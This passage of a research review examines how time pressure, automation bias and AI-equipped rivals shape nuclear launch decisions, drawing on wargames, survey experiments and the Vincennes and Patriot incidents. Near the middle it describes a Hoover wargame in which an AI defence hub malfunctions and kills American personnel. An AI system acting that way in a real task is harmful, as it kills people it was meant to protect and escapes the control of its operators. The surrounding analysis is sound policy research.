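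Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what participants did and of interviews afterwards, for release on 1 December 2025. Researchers could use them to check whether participants who asked about a false alarm, or who took longer to decide, were less likely to launch. Any such link would only be a correlation, since more cautious people may also ask more questions.

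### When the list omits "do not launch"

None of the three sheets of paper in front of Borger offered the choice he made. Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether such an omission matters. Some people saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list included that option. The additional refusals came largely from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

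Weiner infers that these people wanted to refuse all along but lacked the presence of mind to say so. Another explanation is that people treat a printed list as a statement of what is acceptable, so adding "do not launch" makes refusal acceptable. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, prefer the explanation that people construct their preferences as they choose, so there may be no settled wish for the list to reveal. They are campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons, and they list the underlying study, by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and two others, as an unpublished manuscript. Neither account gives the percentages, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

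Adding an option can also make nuclear use more likely. This happened in the survey about an imaginary war with Iran when people saw a smaller strike beside a larger one. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues ran fourteen versions of that survey in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varying the number of civilian deaths and the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued. The troop deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one pair of versions gave no number. Post, Slovic and McDermott report in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that 37.4 per cent changed their preference when the strike with fewer deaths became available.

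These results complicate the case for giving leaders more time. Participants in the Iran survey sat at their own computers with no countdown, yet the list still changed what many of them chose. A president with an extra hour might spend it comparing the same three strikes. Printing "do not launch" on the sheet takes no time and might help even a president who has only six minutes.

Anger could be a further problem that time pressure alone does not explain. When Post and colleagues asked a military sample to imagine being the target of a major escalation, 89 per cent expected to feel high levels of anger and 29 per cent high levels of fear. Earlier research links anger to lower estimates of risk and greater willingness to take it. More time might let anger fade. However, survey predictions are weak evidence of how people would feel in a situation room. Most of these participants were also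 American, and none was a head of state. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* notes that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to let their own psychology shape decisions, so results from American volunteers may be a poor guide to how they would act.

### Experiments that vary the time

To isolate the effect of time, an experimenter has to give some people more of it than others and keep everything else the same. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with gambles and consumer choices. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, describes a typical sequence. Under mild pressure, people work faster. As the pressure increases, they look at less of the information, and eventually they switch to a simpler rule, such as choosing the option that does best on the most important point.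 Switching is often sensible, since in the same research simple rules beat careful weighing when there wasn't enough time to finish the weighing.

Time pressure does not reliably make people reckless either. Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles, and those with the least time took fewer risks and focused more on possible losses. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann found that time pressure made people more cautious when they could only lose money, but had no effect when they could only win it.

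It is hard to say whether a cautious president would launch or wait, because that depends on whether the president focuses on losing the silo missiles or on starting a war by mistake. If pressure narrows attention to the most prominent loss, whoever gives the briefing has a lot of influence over the decision. In the Nuclear Biscuit, the general's countdown made the missiles the most prominent loss.

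A standard model of quick judgements shows why the value of time varies so much. Suppose that noisy evidence about a yes-or-no question arrives at a steady rate, and that a person answers according to the balance of evidence after t minutes. The chance of being right is:

P(right) = Φ(k√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and k measures how informative each minute is. With an invented k of 0.5, the person is right 69 per cent of the time after one minute, 84 per cent after four and 98 per cent after 16. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to four therefore lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points, and cutting it from four to one lowers it by another 15, although the second cut removes only three minutes and the first removes 12. The model also assumes that evidence keeps arriving. If a president already has all the information the sensors can provide, waiting longer improves the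 factual judgement very little, and its value depends on whether the president uses the time to think of another option, as Kennedy did.

The effect of time pressure also depends on skill. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (1988), by Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall, compared players' moves in normal games and in blitz games, where each player has only minutes. Strong players' moves were only slightly worse in blitz, while weaker players' moves got worse by more. Klein's explanation is that experts recognise a familiar kind of position and see a good move without comparing many alternatives.

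Unlike presidents, warning officers are a little like the strong players, since they dismissed false signals every day. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills of a launch decision. Other presidents sometimes joined discussions around a table, but more often they sent someone else. How quickly Petrov and the NORAD staff reached the right answer is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a president could.

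Controlled experiments that vary time in a nuclear decision seem to be rare. Charles Hermann came fairly close in *Crises in Foreign Policy* (1969), in which US Navy petty officers ran imaginary countries while he varied threat, surprise and the time they had to respond. Neither the option-menu surveys nor the published descriptions of the Nuclear Biscuit include a comparison of longer and shorter deadlines. The Nuclear Biscuit could easily provide one by giving some participants six minutes and others thirty, and by making the alarm false in half the runs so that there is a right answer.

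## How people act when the rival has AI: wargames and surveys

The Nuclear Biscuit gave people a deadline but did not vary how much the attacker relied on AI. A few wargames and surveys presented people with a rival that had AI or automated weapons, but did not vary how long they had to decide. These studies come closest to showing how people respond to an automated adversary, though they show more about what people fear and plan than about how they decide in a hurry.

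### RAND's game in East Asia

In a wargame, people play governments or military staffs in an invented crisis, and the organisers work out the results of their moves. Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND described a game about AI and escalation in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate as fast as the machines in it make decisions, according to RAND's interview with her, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines.

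According to Junichi Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, the US-Japanese side mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into the field. The Chinese side left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a planning system called Laoshi, but still had crews aboard much of its less modern fleet.

China began the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on that connection. China then only watched as Japan and the United States, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim.

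Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

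Those were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. But Fukuda's list of moves shows no clear point where speed made the difference. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell why the AI had ordered it. China may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft because nobody would die. The allies sank the submarine only after several provocations. Fukuda blames the escalation on the machines' opaque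 behaviour and the low psychological barrier to destroying uncrewed equipment. A much slower AI could have ordered the same blockade, so the game is better evidence that machines can cause misunderstandings than that they reduce the time people have to decide.

According to Fukuda, RAND thought escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, and much more likely when machines decided and people faced the danger. The disadvantage of the allies' arrangement was that they mostly reacted while China chose when to escalate. But losing the initiative did not necessarily leave them less time to think. They put up with several provocations before they killed anyone, and they withdrew after the missile attack.

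A single exploratory game like this can reveal a danger that its designers had missed. Wong quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that no one, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the players escalated until people died. The game cannot show how often this would happen, because it was run only once and even an outcome with a 5 per cent chance could have turned up. RAND also does not describe a comparison run in which the players faced slower machines.

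A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they also push players towards action more than real life does. Players have set aside the day for the game, so they are unlikely to spend it waiting.

### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, includes the comparison that RAND's game lacked. In early 2023, CSIS ran two games with a total of 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose small ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. The players did not know that Purple was scripted to escalate whatever they did.

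CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it in making decisions.

| Round | What Purple did | What the players chose | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started a crisis with Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options | No significant difference in strategy or in how forceful the options were |
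| 2 | Struck an airfield and a naval base, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's command network to attack | No significant difference in targets or expected nuclear risk |
| 3 | Struck across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | Another military response | No significant difference in expected nuclear risk, but stronger conventional attacks when Purple's AI was unknown |

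In the third round, the players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, hoping that both Purple's leaders and its software would recognise the restraint. The other group hit harder with conventional weapons and called this "escalating to de-escalate". According to CSIS, they were using force to make up for what they did not know.

There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round. Options from the middle of the escalation scale made up 60 per cent of choices when Purple's AI was unknown, against 36 per cent when it was known. CSIS thinks the players were probing Purple to find out what it could do. If so, secrecy about military AI could itself cause inadvertent escalation by leading rivals to probe.

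This finding needs a larger trial. The groups sat in separate rooms, and if the players discussed their options before choosing, one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group. CSIS also compared the groups on at least six measures. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

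The null results are also weak because the groups were so small. If each group had about 15 people and half of one group chose to attack, the games would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if more than nine in ten of the other group did. They would probably have missed a smaller effect, even one that would matter a great deal in a real crisis.

CSIS says its first-round result contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But Purple had AI in both groups, so CSIS could not compare responses to a rival with AI and a rival without it. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. The games did not test time pressure either, because CSIS varied what the players knew about Purple's AI but kept the time they had to respond (D in the earlier formula) the same.

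The players' comments are more informative about time pressure. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis down, such as direct messages to Purple's leaders and mediation by other countries, and were willing to slow their own operations to allow time for diplomacy. These players did not respond to an AI-equipped rival by hurrying, although the game gave them no reason to.

Players who knew about Purple's AI also discussed attacking or deceiving its decision-support software. They thought this might slow the crisis, give people a chance to respond and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. CSIS warns that an attack which blinds an opponent could set off a "dead hand" system that retaliates automatically. Even without such a system, entanglement could lead Purple's leaders to mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Fear of a fast rival could therefore lead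 people to attack the systems that rival needs to recognise restraint.

The players also worried that Purple's software might misclassify extra surveillance flights as preparations to attack. Some doubted that it would, since wars are rare and a program trained on past data should treat more surveillance as routine. Whether it does depends on how a government sets the program's alarm threshold, and American theatre commanders already accept more false alarms in return for speed.

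### Jacquelyn Schneider's crisis games

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied far more players with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports on 580 people who played the same nuclear crisis in many separate games. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable to such an attack.

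These games were about hacking, not AI, but the vulnerable teams, like leaders facing a very fast opponent, might lose the chance to give an order. Schneider and her colleagues found that fear of losing that chance did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage some to predelegate or automate the decision to launch. That partly supports the argument that leaders who expect to run out of time will hand over the decision in advance.

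Teams' confidence in their own advantage turned out to be more dangerous than fear. Many teams with a cyber weapon that could attack the rival's command system used it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this weapon also launched a nuclear attack. A state that believes its AI has given it a similar advantage might behave the same way. The greater danger would then come from the leaders with the faster system, who may be under no time pressure.

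Schneider has since turned to AI directly, and in October 2025 moderated a public discussion at the Hoover Institution of how AI might stabilise or escalate a crisis between the United States and China. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a Hoover wargame about Taiwan that autumn, in which the Vox journalist Joshua Keating joined the Chinese side. In the scenario, so many ships and aircraft were in the area that commanders could no longer track them, and a Chinese militia had already fired on an American helicopter. A Chinese naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire at threats. The hub later malfunctioned and killed American personnel.

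The organisers probably scripted the malfunction, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the pressure to automate through the hub comes from a flood of information, whether or not the American forces have faster AI. This was one journalist's experience of one game, and other teams may have refused the hub.

The Hoover Institution also ran a tabletop game with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about the drones and uncrewed vessels that China and the United States plan to send into the Pacific. Breaking Defense reports that the experts who took part wanted the United States to lead in setting rules to prevent collisions, even if China did not agree to them. Their recommendation shows that specialists take the danger of accidental escalation seriously, but it does not measure how people behave under pressure.

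Two other games compared people with AI instead of having people play against it. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same roles. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game played by two national security councils, one made up of people and the other run by AI. The people repeatedly escalated to show that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively. Over the game, the people also paid more attention to long-term strategy and less to each provocation, while the AI's priorities hardly changed. One game cannot show that people are generally more aggressive than AI, but this one is a reminder that keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee caution.

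### Automated threats as a commitment

An opponent may automate its weapons to frighten the other side rather than to act faster. Nuclear threats between states that can both retaliate are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that automation could make these threats more believable by removing the leader's chance to reconsider.

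They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash. Political scientists call this tying one's own hands. Perimeter was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might use automation to protect a conquest.

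Suppose a state would gain V by crossing a line that its rival defends with a nuclear threat, and would lose N in a nuclear attack. If p is the chance of an attack after it crosses, crossing looks worthwhile only when V > pN. When a person controls the launch, p depends on whether that person goes through with it after the crossing. With a fully automatic system, the rival's leader makes that choice earlier, by switching the system on, and p could be close to 1.

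The target then has the last decision. An automated threat of this kind does not shorten the time its leaders have to deliberate before acting. They can think for as long as the situation on the ground allows, perhaps days if the victim of the invasion can hold out. The leader who made the threat has given up his own deliberation time. Once the target crosses the line, neither side has time to negotiate before the launch, so a mistake is much harder to correct.

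#### What the British public and members of parliament chose

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether they would support using the missiles or aircraft anyway.

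The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated:

| Sample | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Expected chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12 points | Lower | Up 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
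| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant change, about 39% in both versions | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

In the first survey, the share of people who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 per cent to 20 per cent when the threat was automated. But that survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the second survey, since a real system might let someone override it, and the effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. Some of the power of an automated threat may therefore depend on convincing the other side that nobody can override it.

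The members of parliament are the most relevant group, because some of them may have to make or approve such a decision. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. This is odd, because in theory automation deters by making the threat more believable.

In the 2025 version of the study, members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 per cent if NATO crossed the automated line, and the chance of an accidental launch at 28.2 per cent even if NATO stayed behind it. By their estimates, crossing added about 11 percentage points to the risk. When Putin kept control, the figures were 38.5 and 26.3 per cent, so crossing added about 12 points. On these averages, a member who considered only the added risk would have been no more afraid to cross an automated line than a human-controlled one.

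This also casts doubt on Schwartz and Horowitz's argument that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. If e is the chance of an accidental launch even when the target backs down, crossing is worthwhile when V > (p − e)N. A higher e makes backing down less attractive, because the target may suffer a nuclear attack anyway. Fear of accidents is a reason to back down only if doing so would get the machine switched off.

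Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for what the members of parliament did. They may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, and so chose the option that avoided the worst outcome. This explanation assumes they gave the worst outcome more weight than its probability justifies, as many people would if that outcome were nuclear war. Alternatively, they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down before an unprecedented machine. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

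The 9-point figure comes from sorting the answers into those that supported crossing the line and those that did not, which makes the effect look larger than it does on the original scale. On the seven-point scale that the members of parliament used, automation changed the average answer by only 0.18 points. Replacing a vague warning with an explicit nuclear threat changed it by 0.39 points, about twice as much. So Putin might gain more by making the threat explicit than by automating it.

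Respondents in the experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A leader in a real crisis might not have that assurance, because Putin could announce such a system without building it, or build it and secretly keep a way to turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a test or demonstration might persuade the other side, and that even a doubtful claim could have some effect. But software is hard to inspect from a distance.

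Despite these doubts, the surveys found few drawbacks that would deter a leader from trying. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to increase the public's fear of Russia and willingness to spend on defence more than a human-controlled threat would. Neither rose significantly more, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those attitudes close to their limit.

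#### Automation as a signal at sea

Armed forces might also use automation to make conventional threats more believable. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade in which the defender announces that it has switched its weapons to autonomous mode, so that they attack anything that comes within a set distance. Sacks thinks this is most stable when the weapons work predictably and the approaching side knows it, because both sides then know what will trigger an attack. If the weapons are unreliable, or the other side has not understood the announcement, at least one side has to guess when they will attack.

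Players in RAND's game changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. When Japan and the United States put their missile defences in fully autonomous mode near the Senkaku Islands, China did nothing. The signal may have deterred China, or China may have had no plan to attack. Missile defences fire mainly at incoming weapons, so making them autonomous is a much milder threat than automating nuclear launch.

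Signals of this kind could cause trouble if both sides use them. In the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it and can still steer. If two navies switched to autonomous mode at about the same time, before either learned what the other had done, each would be relying on the other to back down when the other no longer could.

### The missing experiment

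Nobody seems to have given people the same crisis and the same AI-equipped rival while varying how long they have to deliberate. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz could not show the effect of time, because it was the same in both versions of the threat. RAND's players faced fast machines, but there was no slower game for comparison.

A good test would need two parts, one for whether a rival's AI makes people choose to decide sooner and one for whether a shorter deadline makes them decide worse. In the first part, every team would have an hour but could answer sooner. Half the teams would be told that AI planned the rival's moves and half that a human staff did, but the moves would be identical. If the first group usually answered after 20 minutes and the second after 50, the belief that a rival is fast would have led teams to decide half an hour sooner, even though both groups had the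 same deadline.

In the second part, every team would face the AI-equipped rival and have 10, 30 or 60 minutes to respond. The organisers would hide evidence that the rival's latest move was an accident, but a team could find it by asking the right person. The organisers could then measure how often teams with each time limit found the evidence, whether anyone proposed waiting, and how many people each team consulted before using force. This would show whether people with less time made more mistakes.

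Such a study would have to be large. If 60 per cent of teams found the evidence with an hour and 40 per cent with ten minutes, researchers would need about 95 teams at each deadline to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With four people in a team and three deadlines, the study would need 1,140 players, about twice as many as in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Testing people individually would take only 285 players, but it would leave out consultation, which is much of what leaders need time for.

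## Can a person still catch a machine's error in the time left?

Officers dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare their screens with data from the radar and satellite sites, and had several minutes to do it. AI decision support may weaken this kind of check. People who work with a reliable machine often stop looking for its mistakes, and someone who does notice one may not have time to confirm it or may not dare to act on it.

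### False prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission by reporting an attack only because the software indicated one, and an error of omission by overlooking a launch on the radar because the software raised no alarm.

Deadlines and workload make omissions more likely by limiting how much a person can look at. Suppose an officer watches 20 displays and needs six seconds to read each. If a problem appears on one display without a prompt and she has 30 seconds to notice it, she can read only five displays, so her chance of reaching the right one is one in four. With 40 displays, it is one in eight.

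A false prompt helps the officer check it by showing her where to look, but it also suggests what she will find, and following it is quicker than checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Blame can also discourage an officer from overruling the machine. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, A the penalty for accepting a false alarm and B the penalty for overruling a real one. An officer who wants to avoid punishment overrules the alarm only if q < A/(A + B). If the penalties are equal, the officer overrules any alarm that is more likely to be false than real. If overruling a real alarm brings nine times the penalty, the officer accepts any alarm with more than a 10 per cent chance of being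 real.

Accountability can help, depending on what superiors ask people to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance.

### Pilots, students and cadets

Skitka and Mosier had already run the best-known early experiments on automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and two colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator whose automated systems sometimes failed. The pilots missed about half of the unannounced failures. When a display showed a false engine-fire message, every pilot who saw it shut down the engine, although the engine's other instruments looked normal. About two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

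*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports an experiment in which eighty students did a simplified flying task, some with a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events and some without. All of them had gauges that they knew to be completely reliable. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it gave no prompt for, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time even though the gauges contradicted it.

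In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised on five aircraft, then judged whether ten more were friendly or hostile, with ten or seven seconds for each. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on a target. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

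People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures measure reliance on AI rather than bias. Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft people could see, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the deadline.

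In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

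The cadets did better, but military training may not have been the reason. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways.

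Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

### A false warning about North Korea

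A student's survey experiment tested automation bias in a situation like Petrov's. It put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they were shown 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. That is about four seconds per indicator if they read them all.

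One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, though the researcher had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One AI group saw reliable assessments in all four, while the other saw one obvious mistake, in which the AI rated a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

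In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a first strike.

| What participants had seen before | Share who launched | Number of people this implies |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| An AI that had been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| An AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

A reliable record more than tripled the share of participants who launched, and a single failure removed the effect, but the result depends on about eight people. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human analyst, so participants may have deferred to anyone who sounded expert. Everyone had the same deadline, so the experiment does not show whether more time would have helped.

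The group that saw the AI fail might also have ignored a correct warning. The experiment could not test this, because the AI was wrong in the final crisis and distrusting it did no harm. A better version would make the final warning true for half the participants.

### Less time, and better explanations

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, with or without an automated aid. When the aid's advice came before the search, people did worse with less time, both with and without the aid. When the advice came after the search, only people without the aid did worse with less time.

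An aid can therefore make up for some lost time, at least if people look for themselves first. Luggage screeners have an easier task than warning officers in one respect, because they can see the evidence directly instead of relying on a distant sensor.

Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably help people catch its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested designs that made people think before they saw the answer, for instance by asking them to decide first or wait. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they liked the designs less. Such designs also take time. A 30-second wait would use up a sixth of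 the three minutes that a leader facing a submarine's missile had left in the earlier illustration.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and recorded what its operators did. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used these recordings to compare the data on the ship's computers with what the crew reported. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

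| Time (GMT) | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code that civilian aircraft use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Same code, about 6,000 feet and climbing | An operator saw a military code and reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | About 7,000 feet and climbing | An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him |
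| 06:52 | Within 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain let it pass the point at which he had planned to fire |
| 06:53 | Within 15 miles, above 11,000 feet and climbing | An operator began reporting that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away, almost 13,000 feet and climbing | The captain fired two missiles |

The radar data were accurate, but the crew misread them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. People were supposed to do that from the data, so Kahn and colleagues are wrong to write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this.

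The design of the equipment made this easier. When the operator selected the airliner on his screen, the device that read identification codes did not automatically follow the plane. For almost 90 seconds it kept reading codes from the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used, and it probably picked up a code from a plane on the ground. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude.

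The crew's worst mistake was to report that the plane was descending. Navy medical experts thought the operator might have been so sure he was watching an attack that his mind rejected the numbers that did not fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Afterwards, several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the computer recorded only after the missiles had hit and the plane was falling. The pilots in the 1998 experiment similarly remembered signs of fire that were never there.

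It is harder to say how much time pressure contributed. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Someone could still have read the altitude in a few seconds. But the crew were also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at high speed. The captain was concentrating on the boats, so he could give the aircraft only part of his attention during those minutes.

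A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft during the same few minutes, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. His job was easier because the plane was not heading for his ship. Some of the Vincennes's time pressure also came from its own actions. It had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, as Crowe acknowledged in 1992, and its distance from the airport limited how much warning it could get.

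The reviewers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent was decisive. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it might have been. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching and did not answer warnings. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

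Crews of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, more clearly trusted a machine too much. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode, according to the Army psychologist John Hawley (CNAS, 2017). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that people kept the final authority to fire in both cases, and quotes Army investigators who described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

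Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes. The computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not easily see what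 other units were tracking.

The Patriot crew followed their rules, but those rules and their training encouraged the error. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised little on false alarms. They had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would have helped even a crew that had no other way to check. But they thought the Tornado was a missile aimed at them, so waiting would have seemed very dangerous.

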